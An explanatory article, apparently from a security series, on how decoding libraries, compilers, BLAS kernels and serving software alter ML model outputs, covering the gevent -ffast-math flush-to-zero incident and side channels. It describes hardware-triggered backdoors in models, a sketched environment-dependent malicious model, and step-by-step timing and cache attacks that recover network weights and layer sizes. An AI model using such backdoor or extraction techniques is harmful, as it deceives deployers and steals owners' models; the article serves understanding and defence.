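# How Libraries, Compilers and Runtime Code Weaken the Security of Machine-Learning Systems

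## What a machine-learning model runs on, and how that code can affect its answers

A trained machine-learning model is a large set of numbers, called weights, and a list of mathematical operations that combine those numbers with an input. To run the model, a computer needs program code that reads the input, carries out the operations and returns a result. The people who train models write very little of this code and get most of it from chip makers, open-source projects and cloud companies.

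Security research on machine learning has mostly focused on attacks on the model, such as inputs crafted to fool it or poisoned training data. *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences by Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024), calls these algorithmic attacks and separates them from system attacks, which go through the software and hardware the model runs on. That software can change the model's answers, reveal secrets or let an intruder in, even when the model's design and training code are sound.

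Machine-learning models run on a large amount of code, much of which their operators did not choose directly. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) assembled a reference stack of 48 open-source projects with documented production use, covering data collection, training and the running of finished models. The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code, and their dependencies add 11,508 packages and another 309 million lines. An operator who chooses these projects therefore also takes on nearly four lines of dependency code for each line in the projects themselves. The count is probably low for the layers that do the arithmetic, because it leaves out the drivers for graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most machine-learning work) and includes only the direct dependencies of C and C++ components.

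### From a photograph to a label

When an app sends a JPEG photograph to an image classifier, a decoding library first has to rebuild the pixels from the compressed frequencies stored in the file. *SysNoise* (2023), a benchmark of mismatches between training and deployment, reports that three common libraries, OpenCV, Pillow and FFmpeg, produce different pixels from the same file, partly because some of them use a faster version of the central calculation. Other code then shrinks the picture to the fixed size that the model accepts. Resizing means estimating colours at positions where the original had no pixel, and two packages can produce different results even when they nominally use the same method. The benchmark also included mismatches in number formats and details of individual layers. Across all the mismatches, none of which was chosen to do harm, classification accuracy fell by up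 to 9.97%.

The pixels then go to the framework, the program in which the developer described the model (usually PyTorch or TensorFlow). The framework may pass the whole description to a deep-learning compiler, which turns it into faster code for given hardware, for instance by merging neighbouring operations. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that XLA, a compiler that began at Google, selects its algorithms automatically according to the workload. It also notes that ONNX, a widely used file format for exchanging models, does not record the order of operations inside a layer, so the model file leaves open some decisions that affect the result.

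Most of the remaining work is matrix multiplication, which a linear algebra library performs. *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends* (Möller, Pirch and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. The library splits the matrices into blocks that fit into the processor's fast memory, multiplies the blocks with a kernel (a small routine that performs one operation on a particular processor) and adds up the partial results. On one Intel server chip, OpenBLAS uses blocks of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers and a 16-by-4 kernel. Other libraries and chips use other sizes. BLAS, the standard interface for such libraries, lets implementers choose them.

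Sometimes the software picks the kernel itself through auto-tuning. It runs short trials just before the real computation and keeps whichever kernel was fastest for that hardware and input shape, as *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) describes.

A hosted language model also needs a serving program, or inference engine. It gathers requests from different users into a batch, which the hardware processes together to make better use of the chip. The serving program also keeps caches. The documentation page *Automatic Prefix Caching* describes how vLLM, a popular open-source serving program, stores intermediate results for text it has already processed and reuses them when a new request begins with the same text.

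| Layer | Examples | Who writes it | Who chooses its settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding and resizing | Pillow, OpenCV, FFmpeg | Mostly open-source projects | The developer of the input code, often by leaving the defaults alone |
| Framework | PyTorch, TensorFlow | Open-source projects with company backing | The model's developer, and the project through its defaults |
| Deep-learning compiler | XLA, TVM, torch.compile | Companies and open-source projects | The engineer who deploys the model, and automatic rules |
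| Linear algebra library | OpenBLAS, BLIS, Eigen, Intel MKL, Nvidia cuBLAS, Apple Accelerate | Open-source and academic groups, chip and device makers | Whoever packages the framework, and automatic rules |
| Kernel | A matrix-multiply routine for one GPU | Library authors, or a compiler that generates it | Usually the library or compiler, at run time |
| Processor | Nvidia or AMD GPU, Intel or ARM CPU | The chip maker (design and driver) | The operator who buys or rents it, and any code that changes its arithmetic mode |
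| Serving program | vLLM, SGLang, TensorRT-LLM | Open-source projects and Nvidia | The operator of the service |

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating point, which represents real numbers with limited precision. The common 32-bit format keeps about seven significant decimal digits. After each operation, the processor rounds the result to a value the format can hold, so the order of operations can change the final answer. A toy format with three significant decimal digits is enough to show this effect.

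When each result is rounded to three significant digits, the order of addition can change which class wins. For example, a class's score might be the sum of 1.00 and four terms of 0.004. If the small terms are added to 1.00 one at a time, each addition gives 1.004, which rounds back to 1.00, so the final score is 1.00. If the small terms are added together first, they make 0.016, and 1.00 + 0.016 = 1.016, which rounds to 1.02. A rival class that scores 1.01 wins under the first order and loses under the second, even though every step in both calculations is correctly rounded.

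The error can be much larger when big numbers cancel. *Reproducible LoRA Inference Through Deterministic Split-K Reduction* (2026) gives the example of adding 10^30, −10^30 and 1. Adding the two big numbers first gives 0, and adding 1 then gives the correct total of 1. If 1 is added to −10^30 first, it is lost in rounding and the total is 0.

When real chips give different results for the same calculation, the differences are usually tiny. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) summed the squares of the entries in a 100-by-100 matrix. Every entry was 0.01, so the sum should have been exactly 1. An Nvidia A100 GPU returned about 0.99999994, and its successor, the H100, returned about 0.99999905. The results differed because the library had selected a different kernel for each chip, and the kernels grouped the additions differently.

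A serving system can change the grouping from one moment to the next in several ways. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) lists the changing set of requests in a batch, kernels that split one long sum among parallel workers, the block size, and the step in which several GPUs combine their partial results. The model's author controls almost none of this. On ARM processors, the hardware and the runtime's rules for picking kernels together determine the order, according to *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026).

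Software makers say fairly openly that their libraries may not always give identical results. Intel's *Numerical Reproducibility* says that the same routine with the same inputs may return slightly different results from run to run, and Intel offers optional modes to prevent this. NVIDIA's manual *cuBLAS* (2026) makes a stronger promise, guaranteeing that any one version of the library gives bit-identical results (equal in every binary digit) at every run on GPUs with the same architecture and number of processing units. The guarantee does not hold across versions or, by default, when a program runs several streams of work at once. PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2021, since updated) says that bit-identical results are not guaranteed across releases or platforms.

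*OPEN-1B* (2026) distinguishes determinism from reproducibility. Determinism means getting the same result again on the same machine in the same environment, while reproducibility, in the strict sense, also requires getting it on different hardware. The "deterministic mode" in most frameworks provides only determinism. Fixing the order of calculations inside one operation is also not enough to make a whole model reproducible, because the model has many other operations.

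Some default settings also reduce precision. On recent Nvidia GPUs, PyTorch by default lets convolutions (the sliding-filter operation in many image models) use only the first ten bits of each input's significant digits. Developers can turn on the same shortcut for matrix multiplication. Multiplying a matrix by the identity matrix, which should leave it unchanged, may then return different numbers.

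Numbers so close to zero that the format needs a special representation for them are called subnormal numbers (PyTorch's note uses the older word, denormal). Many processors handle them slowly, so a setting called flush-to-zero replaces them with zero. Certain 16-bit matrix instructions on AMD's MI200 GPUs do this. PyTorch's note warns that some models may fail to train as a result. By default, PyTorch uses substitute routines for the affected operations in the phase of training where subnormal numbers are most common.

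### When a rounding difference reaches the answer

A classifier's last step is to compute a raw score, called a logit, for each class, and it normally picks the class with the highest logit. In a language model, the classes are the possible next tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest logits are equal. Far from the boundary, a discrepancy in the seventh digit has no visible effect. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) makes this point about medical images, stating that a numerical difference is harmless while the margin between the top two classes is large and becomes visible once it changes the leading class.

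Ordinary questions can bring a model close enough to a tie for small numerical differences to change its answer. Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, asked the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup, with random sampling switched off. The probability of "yes" was 0.3775 on one set-up. On another, "yes" and "no" tied at 0.4999, and on a third "yes" won with 0.5622. These differences are large for rounding errors, but when the probabilities are converted back into logits, the gaps between the two answers are almost exactly 0.5, 0 and 0.25. Such round figures suggest that the systems stored the logits in a coarse 16-bit format, where a small difference earlier in the computation can move a score up or down a whole step. The three set-ups differed in more than one component, so the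 example does not show which one caused the change.

Differences like these can also reveal which software and hardware a service runs on. Wimbauer and colleagues built 30 combinations of serving program, GPU and attention software (attention is how a language model relates tokens to one another). With sampling off, 113 prompts were enough for their classifier to identify every component correctly from the text of the replies alone. At the highest sampling setting they tried, accuracy averaged 76% for the serving program and 58% for the GPU. An attacker could use the result to look up known flaws in the serving program. However, the method requires knowing the model and its standing instructions and rebuilding every candidate system for comparison, which Wimbauer and colleagues consider infeasible for closed services such as OpenAI's.

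### Changed answers, leaks and other people's inputs

Data-dependent behaviour means a result, running time or memory access that varies with the data in a way the model's mathematical definition does not require. It can have three kinds of effect on a user, and a single piece of code can produce more than one.

The same model can give a different label or sentence for the same input because the code beneath it rounds numbers, reorders calculations or resizes images differently. This may be an accident, or it may be a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour planted in a model that appears only under a condition the attacker chose, called the trigger. A familiar trigger is a pattern in the input. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* the trigger is the GPU, so someone who examines the suspicious input on a different device can see a normal prediction.

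A side channel leaks information through running time, memory access, power use or another by-product of a computation, even when the answer is correct. If subnormal numbers slow down a multiplication, an outsider who can time it learns something about the input numbers.

**Influence of one user's input on another's result.** Requests in a batch are mathematically independent, but they share kernels, and batch size can change which kernel runs. According to PyTorch's documentation, the first item of a batched matrix product need not be bit-identical to the same product computed alone. One user's requests can therefore change the rounding in another user's reply. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a mode, which the operator has to enable, that makes output independent of batch size and request order. Users can also share a cache. The vLLM documentation says that reusing stored text prefixes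 does not change outputs. This is true in exact arithmetic, but Wimbauer and colleagues chose cache reuse as one of four stages at which to look for differences between systems.

Another kind of problem is the memory-safety flaw, which lets a program read or write outside the memory set aside for it. An attacker who can control this access may corrupt the program or take it over. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) counted 57 out-of-bounds accesses and 51 buffer overflows (writing past the end of a reserved area) among the reported vulnerabilities of machine-learning packages. Across the packages it studied, the median time from a flaw's introduction to its disclosure was 56.2 months. Once found, though, a memory-safety flaw is clearly a bug, and a patch can remove it. A rounding difference is harder to deal with because every component may be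 working as documented, so there may be no defect to report.

The data a model processes can trigger faults in the libraries it runs on, and some of these faults can change the model's answers. If a matrix contains infinity or an undefined value, some of the external libraries that PyTorch uses may return meaningless results, raise an error or crash the process with a memory fault. Banerjee and colleagues sketch an attack in which a crafted prompt triggers a library bug that makes the program access the same memory rows repeatedly. This would flip bits in neighbouring rows that hold the model's weights, causing the model to misclassify an object.

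### Judging a particular case

A reported failure of this sort is hard to interpret without knowing what varied. Changing the GPU also changes the kernel and sometimes the number format, and a study that changes all three together cannot show which one caused the failure.

Attacks also differ in **what the attacker must control**. Banerjee and colleagues distinguish four levels of access, from remote use of a service, through administrator rights and the ability to issue commands that observe the hardware, up to physical possession of the machine. Some attacks instead require the chance to supply the model, for instance by uploading it to a public site. A fault can also cause harm without an attacker.

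Headlines often omit whether an effect was shown in a laboratory or in production. An experimenter who knows the weights, picks the hardware and fixes the batch size can establish that an effect exists. Showing that it persists under the traffic of a live service requires separate evidence, which is usually harder to get.

The person who notices a fault often cannot fix it. When concurrent streams make cuBLAS results vary, the operator can restore determinism with a setting that uses about 24 MiB of GPU memory, according to NVIDIA. It would be up to NVIDIA to make results agree between versions of the library. The developer who trained the model can do neither for a customer's machine, and may not know which library the customer runs.

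## A compiler option in one package that changes arithmetic for the whole program

A package unrelated to arithmetic can turn on flush-to-zero for a whole program. In 2022 Brendan Dolan-Gavitt of New York University was loading a language model from Hugging Face's Transformers library when NumPy, the standard Python package for numerical arrays, issued a warning that the smallest subnormal number was zero. In the 32-bit format that number should be about 1.4 × 10^−45, so something had changed how the processor was calculating.

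Dolan-Gavitt, who blogs as moyix, described the search in *Someone's Been Messing With My Subnormals!* His Python process had loaded 158 shared libraries, files of compiled code that a program loads as it runs. He loaded them one at a time into a fresh process and repeated the NumPy check after each. The cause was gevent, a package for handling many network connections at once. Its maintainers had compiled it with `-Ofast`, an option of the C and C++ compiler GCC whose name suggests that it only makes code faster.

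### From a compiler option to a processor register

`-Ofast` turns on `-ffast-math`, a set of options that let GCC break the usual floating-point rules. Most of them affect only the code being compiled, but one takes effect at the linking stage, when GCC joins the compiled pieces into a finished file. trofi (2023) found in *-Ofast and -ffast-math non-local effects* that GCC's configuration adds a small precompiled file, `crtfastmath.o`, whenever the link command contains `-Ofast`, `-ffast-math` or `-funsafe-math-optimizations`.

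That file contains a constructor, a function that runs automatically when the library loads. On Intel and AMD processors, the constructor reads a control register called MXCSR, turns on two of its bits and writes it back. According to *Short Note on Costs of Floating Point Operations on current x86-64 Architectures* (2015), bit 15 is flush-to-zero proper, which replaces a subnormal result with zero, and bit 6 is "denormals are zero", which makes the processor treat a subnormal input as zero.

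The reason is speed. kristerw's *Optimizations enabled by -ffast-math* cites a penalty of about 124 clock cycles on Intel's Broadwell chips when an operation on normal numbers gives a subnormal result.

A library can change a program's arithmetic even if the library contains no arithmetic itself. trofi compiled an empty source file with GCC 12 and `-Ofast`, then linked the resulting library to a test program built with ordinary settings. The program classified 2^−1040 as subnormal without the library and as zero with it.

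The option does not always affect the whole program, because each thread has its own copy of the register. Dolan-Gavitt ran a test with four threads, one of which loaded a library built with `-Ofast`, and only that thread changed. The result was posted under Lutomirski's (2012) GCC bug report, *-funsafe-math-optimizations is unexpectedly harmful, especially w/ -shared*. But a new thread starts with the settings of the thread that created it. If the main thread loads gevent at start-up, as a Python program normally would, every thread it creates afterwards also flushes subnormals, while threads that were already running do not. Child processes can also inherit the setting. In a Python forum discussion, *Gevent breaks floating point subnormals*, a developer had to start a fresh process to escape it.

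The register is part of the CPU, so when a model's calculations run on a GPU, the setting affects only the steps that still run on the CPU, such as preparing the input.

### A number that is zero only some of the time

*Defining -ffast-math is hard!* (Boehm, 2025), a paper for the C++ standards committee, gives a short program that shows the effect. The program calls a standard function, `nextafter`, to get the smallest number above zero. It then prints "Positive" or "Wrong", depending on whether the number is greater than zero, followed by the number itself. When compiled with `-ffast-math` on version 16 of Clang, the other major open-source C and C++ compiler, it printed `Wrong: 4.94066e-324`. The function produced the subnormal number and the printing code displayed it, but the comparison treated it as zero.

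Flush-to-zero can also cause errors when both inputs are normal numbers. *The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations* gives the example of x = 2^−1022 and y = 1.5 × 2^−1022. Their difference, 2^−1023, is subnormal in the 64-bit format, so flush-to-zero makes y − x equal 0 even though x and y are different. A program that checks that two numbers differ before dividing by their difference can therefore still divide by zero.

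For an ordinary neural network, the direct error is extremely small. A flush can only discard a value smaller than λ, the smallest normal number, which is about 1.2 × 10^−38 in the 32-bit format. For a sum of n products, *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) derives an error bound whose underflow part is (1 + γₙ)(2n − 1)λ, where γₙ is a small allowance for rounding. With n = 1,000, this is about 2.4 × 10^−35. A difference of that size could change the answer only if two logits were almost exactly tied or later layers multiplied it enormously.

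Iterative algorithms are more exposed, because some rely on subnormals to converge. Haley (2022), in *DSO created with -ffast-math breaks Java floating-point arithmetic*, cites a gevent report in which SciPy, a Python package for scientific computing, took longer to converge. He calls the fault insidious because people get slightly inaccurate results and don't notice. One participant in the Python discussion expected that well-tested 64-bit programs would almost never come near the subnormal range, but thought subnormals could matter in the 32-bit format, which has a much smaller range.

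### Scanning the Python package index

After finding one package, Dolan-Gavitt searched for others in PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. He didn't want to run thousands of unknown libraries, so he wrote a scanner to check each library's constructors for the exact bytes of the start-up code. He then downloaded the precompiled 64-bit Linux files for every version of every package, which came to 269,752 files and 4 terabytes.

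The scanner found the start-up code in 5,830 of roughly 2.4 million shared libraries. Those 5,830 libraries came from only 49 packages. The scanner could miss start-up code with a slightly different byte sequence, so the true number may be higher.

Some of the 49 packages probably use the option deliberately to speed up arithmetic, including a simulator of quantum computers and several machine-learning tools, such as CTranslate2, which runs translation models, and Intel's Neural Compressor. Others looked like mistakes, mostly with one origin. BTrees (a data-structure library), RelStorage (database storage) and perfmetrics (performance reporting) all belong to the Zope Foundation, whose shared build configuration was based partly on gevent's. BTrees, RelStorage and gevent account for 2,442 of the 5,830 libraries, or 42%.

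Dolan-Gavitt counted more than 2,500 packages that could bring one of the affected libraries into a program through their dependencies. Together they had at least 9.7 million downloads in 30 days. One of the packages was AllenNLP, a toolkit for language research. These figures show only possible exposure, because a program may not load a library it depends on, and a program that does load it may never compute a subnormal number.

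### What else fast-math permits

The other permissions affect only code compiled with the option. Compiling a PyTorch model's own routines with `-Ofast` could remove the model's checks for invalid values, but compiling gevent with it doesn't. The examples in the middle column come from kristerw's account of GCC 11.

| Permission | Example | Possible effect in model code |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder additions | Add 1,024 numbers as four partial sums | A near-tie between two classes goes the other way |
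| Cancel terms as in algebra | (x + y) − x becomes y | Code that uses this expression to recover rounding error stops doing so |
| Ignore infinity and NaN | x − x becomes 0 | Checks for invalid values stop working |
| Ignore the sign of zero | x + 0.0 becomes x | A later division by zero gives infinity with the wrong sign |
| Replace division | x / y becomes x × (1 / y) | Normalised values differ in their last digits |
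| Ignore error codes from math functions | A square root becomes one instruction | Error handling that reads the code no longer runs |

Reordering can change what a program does, not just the last digit of a result. Boehm describes a program that tests whether a + b + c is positive and, if so, makes two changes that belong together. An optimiser could split this into two tests and compute the second sum as a + (b + c). If rounding makes only one of the sums positive, the program makes only one of the changes. Compiler writers clearly don't intend this, but Boehm doubts that a language standard could state precisely which transformations to forbid.

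The assumption that NaN never occurs is probably the most dangerous for model code. NaN, short for "not a number", is the result of an invalid operation such as 0 ÷ 0. Training code often checks whether the loss (the measure of the model's error) is NaN, so that it can skip the faulty batch. Under this assumption, the compiler can replace the check with "false", and the faulty batch then corrupts the weights. Assuming that infinity never occurs is also risky, because language models commonly set the scores of forbidden positions to minus infinity.

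Fast-math can also reverse the outcome of a check on a NaN value. Suppose a filter accepts an item if its score is above a threshold and otherwise rejects it. Every ordinary comparison with NaN is false, so the filter rejects a NaN score. Under fast-math, GCC assumes that NaN never occurs and may rewrite the test as "reject if the score is at or below the threshold, otherwise accept". The two versions are equivalent for ordinary numbers, but the second accepts NaN. Jędrzejewski-Szmek, a Fedora Linux developer, had this assumption in mind in 2023 when he argued against making `-Ofast` a default in Fedora.

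Hardware can also defeat such checks. *Apple Neural Engine* (2026), a study of Apple's machine-learning processor, found that the processor returns zero for both infinity minus infinity and the logarithm of −1, where the usual standard requires NaN. A NaN check on the output would miss these errors even if it were compiled correctly.

Other machine-learning software has similar switches. The CUDA compiler for Nvidia GPUs has `--use_fast_math`, which flushes 32-bit subnormals to zero and uses faster, less accurate versions of division, square root and functions such as sine. PyTorch has `torch.set_flush_denormal`, which lets a developer deliberately turn on flushing for the CPU. XLA has a precision flag that contributed to a fault in Anthropic's service.

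### Ten years to change a default

Andy Lutomirski reported the problem to GCC in November 2012, as bug 55522. Within hours, GCC developer Richard Biener agreed that the compiler should leave the start-up code out of shared libraries. Almost nothing then happened until September 2022, when the argument started again as Dolan-Gavitt's findings were circulating.

Andrew Pinski, another GCC developer, saw little reason to act. He thought people who used the option despite the manual's warning that it was dangerous should expect to get hurt. (He also thought that GCC should never have had `-ffast-math`, but that it was far too late to remove it.) Lutomirski replied that the person hurt is often somebody else, who never chose the option. That seems to me to describe the gevent case correctly.

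 Users of Transformers had no way of knowing which options gevent's maintainers had passed to their compiler.

Biener objected that some libraries are written for flush-to-zero, and without the start-up code their behaviour would depend on the program that loaded them. Saving and restoring the register around every public function would avoid this but would probably be too slow. He thought a true fix would make flushing part of each processor instruction. Nvidia's GPU instructions already work that way, so the CUDA option doesn't affect other code.

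Biener also recalled that GCC bundled so many permissions together because the rules of SPEC CPU 2006, a benchmark suite for processors, limited the number of compiler options a tester could use. The 2017 edition dropped that limit.

The developers settled on a narrower change, which first appeared in GCC 13. They removed the start-up code from shared libraries on Intel and AMD processors in December 2022 and on the other affected processors in January 2023. They also added an option, `-mdaz-ftz`, for people on Intel and AMD machines who want the old behaviour. In October 2023 Biener declined to bring the change to GCC 12 because he didn't want to alter behaviour within a release series.

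Clang had copied GCC's behaviour. In April 2024, *Disable FTZ/DAZ when compiling shared libraries by default* (Cranmer, 2024) made the same change as GCC, for Clang 19.

gevent needed two attempts. According to gevent's *Changelog* (2022), version 21.12.0 of December 2021 stopped using `-ffast-math`. It didn't work, because GCC still linked the start-up code when `-Ofast` was present, even alongside an explicit `-fno-fast-math`. Version 22.08.0, released in October 2022, has an entry that begins "Truly disable".

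The maintainers of OpenJDK, the main open-source version of Java, decided to protect Java from other people's libraries. Java's rules require subnormals to work, and Haley's change, merged in November 2023, saves the control register before Java loads a library and restores it afterwards. He acknowledged that the change doesn't cover a library that may be loaded later by another library. Protecting every call from Java into compiled code would prevent more of these cases, but Florian Weimer questioned whether the evidence justified slowing them all down. Haley answered that the alternative was silently corrupted results. Java already had an optional setting that restores the register after such calls, and Ivanov (2022) showed that it caught the problem. OpenJDK's *JDK 8295159* records that the fix for library loading also went into version 21.0.7.

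Python's developers decided against a similar defence. In the forum discussion, they argued that the interpreter should not change a thread's floating-point settings, just as gevent should not have.

### What remains true of current software

The compiler changes cover only shared libraries. If someone builds a main program with `-Ofast` or `-ffast-math`, GCC and Clang still add the start-up code by default on Intel and AMD machines running Linux, and that code changes the arithmetic of every library in the program. trofi points out that library authors don't usually test with `-Ofast`, so the first sign of trouble may be corrupted data in a finished application. This matters less for Python users, because the main program is normally the Python interpreter and packages come as shared libraries.

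Files compiled before the change still contain the old code, so upgrading the compiler doesn't fix a program that still uses gevent 21.12.0. Recent versions of gevent came out well after the fix; gevent's *Changelog* (2026) lists version 26.5.0, from May. Dolan-Gavitt's figure of 49 packages counts every version published up to September 2022, so it doesn't measure how many packages are affected today.

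The mistake recurred in 2023, when version 1.0.19 of the encryption library libsodium adopted `-Ofast` by default. Tests of the Bitcoin software bitcoind then began to fail when converting numbers to text and back. bitcoind didn't call libsodium, which had come in through the messaging library libzmq. libsodium's maintainers withdrew the default.

A quick test in Python is to halve `sys.float_info.min`, the smallest positive normal 64-bit float, and check whether the result is zero. The test covers only the thread that runs it.

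### Whether an attacker could use it

There appears to be no published attack on a model that uses `-ffast-math`. The documented harms are slower convergence, failed tests and incorrect arithmetic in small demonstration programs. An attacker who can get a malicious package into a program can already run code there, and has easier ways to tamper with a model.

A malicious model supplier might have more use for the effect. In 32-bit arithmetic, 10^−30 × 10^−10 gives the subnormal number 10^−40, and multiplying that by 10^38 and then by 100 gives about 1. Flush-to-zero replaces the subnormal number with 0, so the final result is also 0. A network that relied on this calculation could behave differently depending on which packages the user had loaded. This is only a calculation, though, and weights as extreme as 10^38 would be easy to spot.

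The closest published attack changes the floating-point settings directly. *Faulty Point Unit* (Alder, Van Bulck and colleagues, 2022) examined seven support systems for enclaves, which are areas of memory that Intel's SGX technology isolates from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. An attacker who controls the surrounding program can set the floating-point registers just before the processor enters the enclave, and in five of the seven systems the software inside the enclave failed to reset them properly.

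Alder and colleagues used this to reduce the precision of x87, an older floating-point unit, from 64 significant binary digits to 24. An image-recognition network inside the enclave then persistently misclassified its input. They could also recover some of a network's secret weights by making the processor raise an error on any subnormal input and watching for that error.

The attack requires control of the program that calls the enclave, and the loss of precision affects only code that uses the x87 unit, which modern compilers seldom use. Intel, Microsoft and the security company Fortanix all patched their software. Microsoft and Fortanix had to patch theirs twice, because their first patches still let an attacker turn x87 results into NaN.

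## Running time and memory access that reveal a model's weights and structure

The delay that subnormal numbers cause on many processors can reveal a model's weights. If an attacker chooses one of the two numbers in a multiplication and can time the operation, a sudden delay shows that the result has become subnormal. The attacker can then work out the other number.

In *Reverse-Engineering Deep Neural Networks Using Floating-Point Timing Side-Channels* (2020), Gongye, Fei and Wahl copied a complete small neural network by exploiting the extra time a processor takes when a multiplication gives a subnormal result. On their Intel i7-7700, multiplying two normal numbers took about 10 clock cycles when the result was normal and 124 when it was subnormal. Other researchers had already used such delays to read pixels in a web browser. The makers of Firefox, Safari and Chrome later fixed pixel-stealing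 flaws, according to the slides *Data Dependent Instruction Timing Channels*.

### Finding a weight from a delay

In the 32-bit format, the smallest normal number is about 1.1755 × 10^−38. Suppose a neuron multiplies its input by a secret weight of 0.0125 and an attacker can send any input. The attacker looks for the input at which the delay begins, halving the search range at each step. The numbers in this example are invented, apart from the cycle counts, and the attacker can't see the second column.

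| Input sent | Product | Cycles | What the attacker learns about the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0 × 10^−37 | 1.250 × 10^−38 | 10 | At least 0.01176 |
| 9.0 × 10^−37 | 1.125 × 10^−38 | 124 | Below 0.01306 |
| 9.5 × 10^−37 | 1.188 × 10^−38 | 10 | At least 0.01237 |
| 9.25 × 10^−37 | 1.156 × 10^−38 | 124 | Below 0.01271 |
| 9.375 × 10^−37 | 1.172 × 10^−38 | 124 | Below 0.01254 |

Each bound on the weight is the smallest normal floating-point number divided by the input. After five measurements, the weight is known to lie between 0.01237 and 0.01254, and ten more would narrow that range to about one part in 77,000.

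Gongye and colleagues assumed that the attacker could time only a whole layer, not its individual neurons. They set every input but one to zero, so that only one multiplication mattered in each neuron. As the remaining input shrinks, the layer's total time rises by about 114 cycles whenever another neuron's product becomes subnormal, and the input value at which this happens gives the size of that neuron's weight for that input.

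The attacker can't tell from the steps which neuron a weight belongs to. To find out, the attacker turns on two inputs and uses a similar delay that occurs when numbers are added. Two products that almost cancel leave a subnormal sum, but only if the same neuron adds them. The attacker reverses the sign of one input and compares the two times to learn whether the weights share a neuron and whether their signs agree.

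The attack recovered the actual signs, and the biases (the constant that each neuron adds to its sum), from the network's outputs. The network used ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so if changing a neuron's sum has no effect on the output, the sum is negative. Once the first layer is known, the attacker can choose inputs that produce the values needed to attack the second, and continue this way through the later layers.

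The test network recognised handwritten digits. It had 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 50 neurons and 10 outputs, for a total of about 42,300 weights and biases. The attack took less than an hour, and the copy matched the original's accuracy of 96.04%.

The attack works even if the weights are encrypted or locked in an enclave, but the attacker must know the number of layers and neurons, see the outputs and time each layer precisely. The program must also compute the neurons one after another. The researchers ran the experiment on their own workstation, where they could repeat each timing 100 times.

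I would add that the program has to accept inputs as small as 10^−36, which rules out many ordinary applications. An image classifier that takes pixel values from 0 to 255 and scales them to between 0 and 1 never receives a non-zero input below about 0.004. Multiplying that by 0.0125 gives 0.00005, which is far above the subnormal range.

### Layer sizes from the processor's cache

An attacker may be able to learn a model's layer sizes from the matrix-multiplication library it uses. *Cache Telepathy* (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, 2020) reduced the possible designs for the distinct layers of VGG-16, an image classifier, from more than 5.4 trillion to 16.

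They did it by monitoring the processor's cache, a small, fast memory for recently used code and data. (A serving program's cache of stored prompts is separate and has its own timing leaks.) The processor's cores often share the largest part of the cache, so a program on one core can detect some of what a program on another is doing.

Yan and colleagues used two known techniques. One of them, Flush+Reload, works when the attacker and the victim share a copy of the library in memory. The attacker removes a piece of the library's code from the cache, waits, and times how long it takes to read that code again. A fast read means the victim ran the code in the meantime.

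Prime+Probe doesn't need a shared copy. The attacker fills part of the cache with their own data and later checks whether the victim's activity has displaced any of it. The measurements are noisier, but the technique suits clouds better because most providers turn off this kind of memory sharing.

When OpenBLAS multiplies two matrices, it copies each block into a buffer before multiplying it, using a different function for each matrix. The attack program checked every 2,000 cycles whether either function had run. The sequence of calls shows how many blocks the library processed, and the block sizes are in OpenBLAS's public source code.

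On the test machine, one of the block sizes was 512 rows. OpenBLAS divides the rows left after the full-size blocks equally between the last two blocks, which therefore take less time. If the attacker counts five blocks along that side of the matrix and the last two take three-quarters as long as the others, those two have 384 rows each, and the matrix has 3 × 512 + 2 × 384 = 2,304 rows. When a side is two blocks or shorter, there is no full-size block to compare with, so the attacker learns only a range for its length.

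The matrix sizes then give the network's structure:

- In a fully connected network, the library does one multiplication per layer, and the size of the weight matrix gives the number of neurons.
- In a convolutional layer, the number of rows in one matrix is the number of filters, and a ratio of two matrix sizes gives the square of the filter width.
- A longer pause than usual between two multiplications suggests a shortcut, a connection that skips layers.

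Filter widths have to be whole numbers, which rules out many of the values in an uncertain range.

The attack also worked on Intel MKL, whose source code is not public. Yan and colleagues found its block sizes by making the matrices gradually larger and noting when the library needed another pass through its loop. The results varied a lot with the library and the technique:

| Library and technique | Candidates for VGG-16 | Candidates for ResNet-50 |
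|---|---|---|
| No attack | More than 5.4 × 10^12 | More than 6 × 10^46 |
| OpenBLAS, Flush+Reload | 16 | 512 |
| OpenBLAS, Prime+Probe | 16 | 512 |
| MKL, Flush+Reload | 64 | 6,144 |
| MKL, Prime+Probe | 1,936 | 5.7 × 10^15 |

The large number in the last row comes from small matrices. MKL handles these with a single loop, without first copying the blocks, and Prime+Probe could not trace that code's execution.

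The starting figures depend on which designs are considered reasonable. For VGG-16, 352 combinations of filter number and filter size are allowed for each of five distinct layers, which gives 352^5, or about 5.4 × 10^12, candidates. The starting figures also depend on the attacker already knowing the number and type of layers. The reduced figures are more informative because they show how much work remains. At two GPU-days per candidate and $3 an hour, training all 16 VGG-16 candidates would cost about $2,000, and training the 6,144 candidates for ResNet-50 on MKL would cost more than $884,000.

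The attacker's program has to run on the same chip as the model. In the experiment, both ran under one operating system on a four-core machine, each pinned to its own core, and the network used a single thread. The experiment shows that the library leaks the sizes, but they would be harder to recover on a busy cloud server. Dizani (2025) also objects that an earlier cache-timing attack on network architectures works only with particular machine-learning libraries and requires the attacker to share the machine.

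Yan and colleagues thought that changing the library's blocking slightly would barely help, and that removing it would make multiplication very slow. They considered it more practical to divide the cache between programs, which some Intel processors already support.

Even an attacker who can measure only a network's total running time can estimate its depth, because running time grows with the number of layers. *Stealing Neural Networks via Timing Side Channels* (2018) gave this estimate to a search program, which built a substitute whose test accuracy was within 5% of the original's.

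### Multiplication and ReLU on small processors

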